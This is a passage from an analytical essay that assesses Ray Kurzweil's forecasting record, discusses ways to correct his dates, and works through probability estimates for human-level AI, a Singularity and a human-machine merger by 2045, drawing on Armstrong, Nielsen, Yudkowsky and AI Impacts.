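- intelligent teaching programs
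- synthetic voices that sound fully human
- live transcription for deaf people

The other two are about loudspeakers and nanoengineered machines. On his own marking, then, speech and teaching software was his weakest area in 2009.

Kurzweil graded his hardware forecasts generously. An outside judge would count his forecasts of three-dimensional chips, eyeglass displays and computers in jewellery as wrong, which would make his hardware record look much worse. His software forecasts tend to come true about a decade late. For example, phones could transcribe speech and translate conversations well by about 2020. Many of his forecasts about new materials and machines have not come true at all, and by about 2020 nobody was any closer to making circuits from nanotube lattices.

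Kurzweil's forecasts about ordinary computing hardware were more accurate. He correctly predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations a second by 2009, that portable computers would replace desktops, and that solid-state memory would replace spinning disks in small devices. These forecasts extended trends in existing products. He did worse when he assumed that a new kind of hardware would arrive to keep a trend going.

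Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were least accurate on virtual reality. Armstrong's assessors agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements, all of which they marked false, and virtual reality featured heavily among them. However, there is little evidence that his accuracy divided neatly by field. Another reader ran a statistical analysis of the 2020 marks to see whether the forecasts fell into natural groups. The strongest factor explained only 14 per cent of the variation and the next 11 per cent, so no pattern dominated, although some of the weaker factors may have corresponded to groups such as the virtual reality forecasts.

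Some forecasts failed because people did not want to use the available technology. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to be remote by 2019. The software existed, but people preferred to meet in person. Both forecasts seem to have come true a few months later, when Covid-19 closed schools and offices, but Armstrong told his assessors to judge the world as it was in 2019. Similar reluctance could delay the merger of humans with machines even after engineers have made it possible.

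### How hard were these forecasts to get right?

A score of 42 per cent would be a failure only if the forecasts were easy. Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive because many of the statements were specific, and a specific statement can be false in far more ways than it can be true. One of their examples is Kurzweil's forecast that people would pool spare computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Volunteers did link their home computers, and the largest network was running at nearly four million billion calculations a second in 2010. That was about a fifth of the capacity he had specified, though he marked the forecast correct. Someone who had read the book in 1999 would still have had a better idea of what was coming than someone who had not.

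Rennie is less impressed, because he thinks the clearest successes were not original. Kurzweil's admirers often praise him for foreseeing the public internet in his 1990 book, but the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981. By 1987, people were using nearly three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers. Armstrong decided not to penalise obvious forecasts, since almost any correct forecast looks obvious once it has come true. That seems the safer choice, because most people in 1990 may not have expected to live in an online society, even though the French network proves that it was possible to imagine one.

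In the earlier book, written in the 1980s, Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. That forecast was easy to check because it gave a clear date and a specific event. Many of his other forecasts are less specific, so their accuracy is easier to dispute.

The fairest comparison would be with other people's forecasts from the same years, and Luu made a rough one by applying his strict marking to other futurists. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business author Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's 7 per cent is about normal for the profession. He gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50 per cent, which he credited to Yegge's deep knowledge of the industry, and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mostly because Caplan bets against other people's rash claims. Luu chose Yegge and Caplan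 because he remembered them doing well, so they are not a fair sample. A forecaster can also get a perfect score by predicting that little will change, but that approach would have missed the rise of AI.

Few futurists make forecasts that are as easy to check as Kurzweil's. Many avoid dates or describe trends too vaguely to score, as Luu found with Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, two of the best-known names on his list. In 2020, Armstrong thanked Kurzweil for having "the guts and the courtesy" to write his forecasts down with dates. He added that he strongly suspected most people's 1999 forecasts about 2019 would have been a lot worse, though this can't be tested properly because most people didn't write any.

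Kurzweil's opinion of his own record is harder to defend. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that he does not make good use of feedback, and that his model of steady exponential trends in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgement. They tested the model by asking whether it would have held if history had gone slightly differently. It passed for modern computing, because it is hard to imagine an industrial civilisation in which computers did not keep improving. When extended to the whole evolution of life and technology, it failed, because a meteor or a worse plague could easily have shifted its dates by centuries or far longer.

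That advice was sound in 2014, but it supports 2045 less than it may seem to. The trend that passed the test is exponential growth at a steady rate, whereas the 2045 date requires the rate itself to rise. Kurzweil said in 2010 and again in 2024 that his price forecasts were on schedule. By 2024 they were well behind, and a forecaster who noticed that kind of error would have moved the 2045 date.

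### Two ways to correct his dates

If Kurzweil's predictions consistently come true late, a reader could adjust his dates. One popular suggestion is that he describes the right world ten years too early. On this view, the world he predicted for 2009 arrived in about 2019, human-level AI will arrive in 2039, and the Singularity will arrive in 2055. Another suggestion is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI within thirty years, so it would take sixty and arrive in 2059. In 2005 he predicted the Singularity in forty years, so it would take eighty and arrive in 2085.

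Both corrections move Kurzweil's ten-year forecasts from 2009 to 2019, so those forecasts can't help us choose between them. His forecasts for 2019 can, because they should come true in 2029 if we add ten years and in 2039 if everything takes twice as long. In 2020 one reader of Armstrong's results gave the ten-year correction a 15 per cent chance of being right and the doubling correction 25 per cent. Armstrong doubted that any consistent correction would work. He also noticed that most of the forecasts will stay true once they come true, so Kurzweil's score is bound to rise over time. A rising score would therefore be weak evidence for either correction.

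Evidence from outside the 1999 book helps. The table applies both corrections to six forecasts.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date, and when he gave it | If he is ten years early | If things take twice as long | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones translate conversations | 2009 (in 1999) | 2019 | 2019 | Arrived in the late 2010s |
| Longevity escape velocity | 2011 (in 2001) | 2021 | 2021 | Not reached |
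| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps | 2025 (in 2005) | 2035 | 2045 | On course for about 2037 |
| Programmable nanorobots keep people healthy | About 2026 (in about 2006) | 2036 | 2046 | Not invented |
| Human-level AI | 2029 (in 1999) | 2039 | 2059 | Partly reached |
| The Singularity | 2045 (in 2005) | 2055 | 2085 | Not reached |

The idea that everything takes twice as long fails badly for AI. If it were right, machines in 2026, 27 years after the 1999 book, would have been about as capable as Kurzweil expected them to be in 2012 or 2013. Instead, they passed short Turing tests in 2025, four years before his date for a longer one, and by late 2026 they were proving famous theorems and doing much of the coding at AI companies. Defending 2059 would mean arguing that AI will take another 33 years to become reliable at ordinary office work. Even the ten-year correction now looks pessimistic for AI, although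 it could still prove right if progress on long, messy tasks stalled.

The right correction to Kurzweil's forecasts for the price of computing depends on how far ahead one looks, because the delay grows with time. Adding ten years works well for the $1,000 computer with the power of a brain, which should arrive about twelve years late. On current trends, $1,000 will buy the 10²⁶ calculations per second of his 2005 criterion somewhere between 2079 and 2094. Doubling the 40 years from 2005 to 2045 gives 2085, which falls inside that range, so "twice as long" fits the trend in computing prices for this one criterion. That correction doesn't account for the extra money that companies now spend on chips or the power needed to run them.

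The choice of starting year also matters. Kurzweil repeated the 2045 date in 2024, and doubling the 21 years then remaining gives 2066, whereas doubling the wait from 2005 gives 2085. Counting from 2005 is a better test of his original reasoning, because counting from 2024 gives him credit for still believing the date after nineteen more years of evidence. He would deserve more credit for that if he had a record of changing his mind.

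For biology and nanotechnology, both corrections look too small. Longevity escape velocity should have arrived by 2021 under either one. In 1999 Kurzweil also forecast that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built atom by atom, with their own computer controls. He marked this partially correct, citing the small features on ordinary chips. The closest match so far is a light-powered swimming robot with an onboard computer, which American engineers announced in December 2025. That was 26 years after the forecast instead of ten, and they did not build the robot atom by atom.

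If the merger with machines slipped by the same proportion, counting from 2005, it would come in about 2109. One example is far too little evidence to justify that date, and human-level AI might speed up nanotechnology research and reduce the delay. But any correction to Kurzweil's dates should differ for each part of the forecast, because AI is running close to his schedule while nanorobots are decades late.

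## Turning the objections into a probability

Someone who sees a 45 per cent chance of a Singularity by 2045 and someone who sees a 1 per cent chance would both call Kurzweil's date too optimistic, although they disagree widely about how likely it is. To compare their views, a reader needs a probability from each of them for the same date.

### What a single year can mean

A forecaster who names one year might mean the most likely year, the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent (the median), or the year by which the event is almost certain to have happened. These can be decades apart, because an event can come very late but cannot come before today. The table shows how much the choice matters for 2045. It assumes that the wait from 2026 follows a log-normal curve with a moderate spread (σ = 0.7), a common model for delays that has a long tail of late dates.

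| If 2045 is | Chance by 2045 | Even chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely year | 24% | 2057 | 2102 |
| The median | 50% | 2045 | 2073 |
| A deadline, with 90 per cent confidence | 90% | 2034 | 2045 |

Kurzweil rarely makes clear which he means. His 2005 calculation gives the year in which a rising line crosses a threshold, with no margin of error. But he sometimes talks as if 2045 were a deadline. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI, and he has called the date conservative. He treats 2029 similarly: he told Science Friday that machines would probably pass the Turing test sooner, but kept the date anyway. If 2045 is a deadline, he is making a much bolder claim than most of his critics realise. A reasonable compromise is to read 2045 as his median,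 which makes it too optimistic if the chance of a Singularity by then is below 50 per cent.

Journalists have confused these meanings before. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that several newspapers had misreported how far the group's forecasts had moved, because they compared the year it had earlier considered most likely with its new medians. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

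### Nielsen's three steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed a simple way to estimate the chance of a Singularity in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011). He started from Vinge's version of the event, which has three stages:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.
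- C: the result transforms the world beyond recognition.

The chance of the last stage is then

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

where p(B|A) means the chance of B if A happens. The formula is exact as long as C cannot happen without B, and B cannot happen without A.

Nielsen asks what range of probabilities a reasonable person could defend, given how little anyone understood about intelligence, and does not argue for particular values. People are usually too sure of themselves. In a 1960 experiment, subjects who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. Nielsen would therefore find it hard to take seriously anyone who gave human-level AI within a century a 1 per cent chance, because that would require a deep insight into how thinking works. He objects to 99 per cent for a similar reason, and adds that civilisation might suffer a major setback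 in that time.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Transformation, given rapid self-improvement | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to just over 70% | About 1% to 50% |

He concludes that even a determined sceptic should allow one chance in 500, which is too high to ignore. That was a good answer to people who dismissed the idea as science fiction. But the ranges reflect modesty more than evidence, and multiplying three steps capped at 0.9 can never give more than 73 per cent, however strong the evidence becomes. His figures also run to 2111 and were made before language models. By late 2026 AI was proving famous theorems, so a value of 0.1 for the first step would be very hard to defend.

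### The same method applied to 2045

Nielsen's formula needs two changes before it can test Kurzweil's date. The steps need earlier deadlines, and the formula needs a second route to transformation. If AI reached human level and then improved at only an ordinary pace, companies could still run millions of cheap AI workers, and these might change the world profoundly without any runaway progress. The chance of transformation by the end of 2045 is then

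p(A) × [p(B|A) × p(C|A and B) + p(no B|A) × p(C|A but no B)]

The inputs below are illustrations that don't come from any survey or model, and readers can replace them with their own. "Transformation" means that AI far more capable than people has changed ordinary life at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. "Merger" means that at least a thousand people have brain connections that meet the 2024 criterion.

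| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by the end of 2040 | 60% | 95% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 30% | 85% |
| Transformation by 2045, given both | 40% | 85% |
| Transformation by 2045, given human-level AI but no rapid self-improvement | 10% | 50% |
| *Transformation by the end of 2045* | *11%* | *76%* |
| Merger by 2045, given transformation | 2% | 30% |
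| *Merger by the end of 2045* | *0.2%* | *23%* |

The sceptic's first result comes from 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.11.

The merger is always less likely than the transformation in this calculation, because it needs everything the transformation needs plus a working brain connection. (A merger without superhuman AI is possible in principle, but at the recent pace of implant development it would come far too late to matter.) This enthusiast should therefore call 2045 too cautious for the transformation and too optimistic for the merger. If the merger must also reach ordinary people, and the enthusiast gives that a 40 per cent chance once a thousand volunteers have it, the merger's probability falls from 23 to 9 per cent.

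The sceptic and the enthusiast disagree mainly about what would happen after human-level AI. If the sceptic accepted the enthusiast's 95 per cent for human-level AI, the chance of transformation would rise only from 11 to 18 per cent. If the sceptic kept the original 60 per cent but accepted the enthusiast's view of what happens afterwards, it would rise to 48 per cent. More impressive models will therefore not settle the argument without evidence of how much AI speeds up research and how quickly the rest of the economy can respond.

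### Ways to get the arithmetic wrong

The commonest mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is generally fast, in which case each of three steps has a 90 per cent chance, and an even chance that it is slow, in which case each has 10 per cent. Taken alone, every step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. The true figure is

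½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.37

or nearly three times as high. Once the first step succeeds, progress is probably fast, so the second step has an 82 per cent chance.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50 per cent chance at each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74 per cent, and Trump won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who described this case, thinks people find it very hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages went well. Someone who did not expect AI to prove major theorems by 2026 should likewise raise their estimates for the later steps, as well as crossing off the first.

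Yudkowsky calls this style of argument the "multiple-stage fallacy". He adds that people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a critic can make almost anything look impossible by listing enough stages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4 per cent. Their average step had a chance of about 58 per cent, but even ten steps at 90 per cent each would give only 35 per cent. They were estimating the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. That is a high bar, so a low answer was not absurd in 2023, but theirs was so low in large part because they multiplied so many steps.

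Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky ridiculed Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replies that he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He also argues that listing the steps makes people think them through and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to finish too soon. Kaufman seems right that the multiplication itself is sound. A forecaster can check the inputs by redoing the calculation with three steps instead of ten, since widely different answers would mean that at least one set of inputs is wrong.

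Leaving out alternative routes also makes the answer too low. Without the second route in the table, the sceptic's chance of transformation would be 7 per cent instead of 11. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by listing enough speculative routes to make success look almost certain. Ten independent routes with a 20 per cent chance each would give an 89 per cent chance that at least one works.

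The last mistake to avoid is counting one objection twice. Suppose a sceptic lowers the probability of rapid self-improvement from 60 to 30 per cent because experiments and chip factories are slow. If the sceptic then halves the probability of transformation for the same reason, that objection has cut the product to a quarter of its original value. By that step, the sceptic is already assuming that rapid self-improvement has happened, so slow experiments cannot have prevented it. The second reduction needs a different reason, such as regulation or slow adoption.

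A critic whom Sanders answers on the Effective Altruism Forum found a subtler version in the 2043 estimate. The estimate includes a 10 per cent chance that a pandemic derails progress, even if the technical steps have succeeded. But if those steps succeeded, no pandemic in 2025 can have stopped them. Only later pandemics should count, so the 10 per cent is too high if it covers the whole period.

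### When to trust a record and when to trust a mechanism

A forecaster's record is most useful when the new forecast resembles the old ones. Kurzweil did well when he predicted ordinary computing ten years ahead, so another ten-year forecast about ordinary computing would deserve some trust. The 2045 date was a forty-year forecast when he made it, and none of his forty-year forecasts has reached its target date yet.

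When people can measure the quantities and understand the causes, reasoning from those causes is a better guide than a forecaster's track record. This applies to the price of chips, the heat from erasing a bit and the length of a drug trial. For example, we can work out that 10³⁵ calculations per second would need an enormous amount of power without knowing how often Kurzweil has been right.

For the arrival of human-level AI, the mechanism is less clear, but one can look at how similar forecasts have done. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) studied 95 predictions of when it would arrive, from a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. But AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that his method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years"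 fifty years apart.

The predictions often differed by fifty years or so. More than a third were for 16 to 25 years ahead, which fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Kurzweil's two dates don't fit this pattern, because they were thirty and forty years ahead when he chose them and he has not changed them since.

Armstrong and Sotala also found little evidence that forecasters choose dates just early enough to save their own lives. Kurzweil is easy to suspect of this, since he would turn 97 in 2045, but only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

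The study's most striking finding, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, was a mistake, which Armstrong and colleagues repeated in 2014. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace showed that the spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model, and Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both categories. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and observed that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

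When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, the groups' predictions looked quite different. In the table, "general AI researchers" are people working specifically on human-level AI. The dates are medians for predictions made since 2000, and the last two columns come from Armstrong's revised analysis.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predicted it 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
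|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| General AI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Only six futurists and six "others" made predictions after 2000, so the first and last dates are very rough. The order might arise because people closer to the work know more, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes some bias of the second kind as likely but does not rule out the first explanation. Similar people also gave dates about ten years later in surveys than in public statements, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

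Armstrong and Sotala drew another doubtful conclusion from the 15 predictions that had already failed. Because the failed predictions looked like the rest, they inferred that newer predictions probably shared the same faults. But a forty-year forecast from 1990 could not have failed by 2012, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains in general terms. A list of early failures therefore contains too many short forecasts, so comparing it with all forecasts is misleading.

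The remaining objections make a good case for wide margins of error, but they give much less support for automatically adding years to every AI forecast. Lifland did something like that in 2021, when he assumed that people interested in AI were biased towards early dates, and his median for human-level AI was 2060. A year later he admitted he had badly underestimated how fast models would improve on two benchmarks. His assumption about bias was sensible, but the models' performance turned out to be better evidence, and by January 2026 his median was 2035.

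Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that follows from enough money and effort, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, and their best example is the steady improvement of chips. Their example of insight is solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and they asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would do it. They concluded that predicted dates for anything that needs insight should carry far more uncertainty. If AI can produce new ideas on demand, some problems that used to need insight may become grind, and the history of slow fields will be a poorer guide. For now, a brain connection still needs several inventions that nobody knows how to make, so a forecast of the merger should have a much wider margin of error than a forecast of chip prices.

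### What each objection does to the date

Objections to Kurzweil's forecast affect its probability in different ways, though critics often add them up as if each made the same event less likely. Some imply only that the event will come later, others apply to just one criterion, and a few imply that there is no single event to assign a date to. The table sorts the main objections by type.

| Objection | Effect | Input to change |
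|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find and experiments take time | Delay | Rapid self-improvement |
| Factories and power stations take years to build | Delay | Transformation, given human-level AI |
| Medical trials are slow | Delays the 2024 criterion | Merger |
| Nanorobots could not work in the brain as Kurzweil describes | Threatens the 2024 criterion only | Merger |
| Computing gets cheaper too slowly | Delays the 2005 criterion by decades | None |
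| 10³⁵ calculations per second would need too much power | Rules out the 2005 criterion on Earth, unless reversible computing succeeds | None |
| A calculation is not a unit of intelligence | Denies that the 2005 criterion measures a Singularity | None |
| Kurzweil defines the Singularity in several ways | Denies that there is one event to date | None, until the reader chooses a definition |

The effect of a delay depends on the original forecast. In the log-normal example, someone with a median of 2045 who accepts an objection that implies a ten-year delay must lower the probability by 2045 from 50 to 14 per cent, while someone who started at 90 per cent would drop to 58 per cent. This is one reason people who expect human-level AI very soon seem unmoved by objections that others find very damaging.

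The two objections about computing power don't affect the probability estimate, because none of its inputs depends on whether anyone reaches 10³⁵ calculations per second. They are among the best-supported objections to Kurzweil, and they almost settle whether the 2005 criterion will be met, but they provide little evidence about whether AI will transform the world by 2045.

Objections about definitions should not lower the probability either, because vague wording makes success easier to claim and so raises the chance that the forecast will be judged correct. Averaging the enthusiast's 76 and 23 per cent would not help, because the result would not be the probability of any particular event.

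Some philosophical objections don't change any of the figures. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. Armstrong and Sotala observe that this argument would still hold if an AI behaved exactly like a person, so it gives little help in predicting when such an AI will arrive. They make a similar point about Bruce Edmonds's result that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. A machine could still outperform people in every situation that people meet, and the steps above require no more than that.
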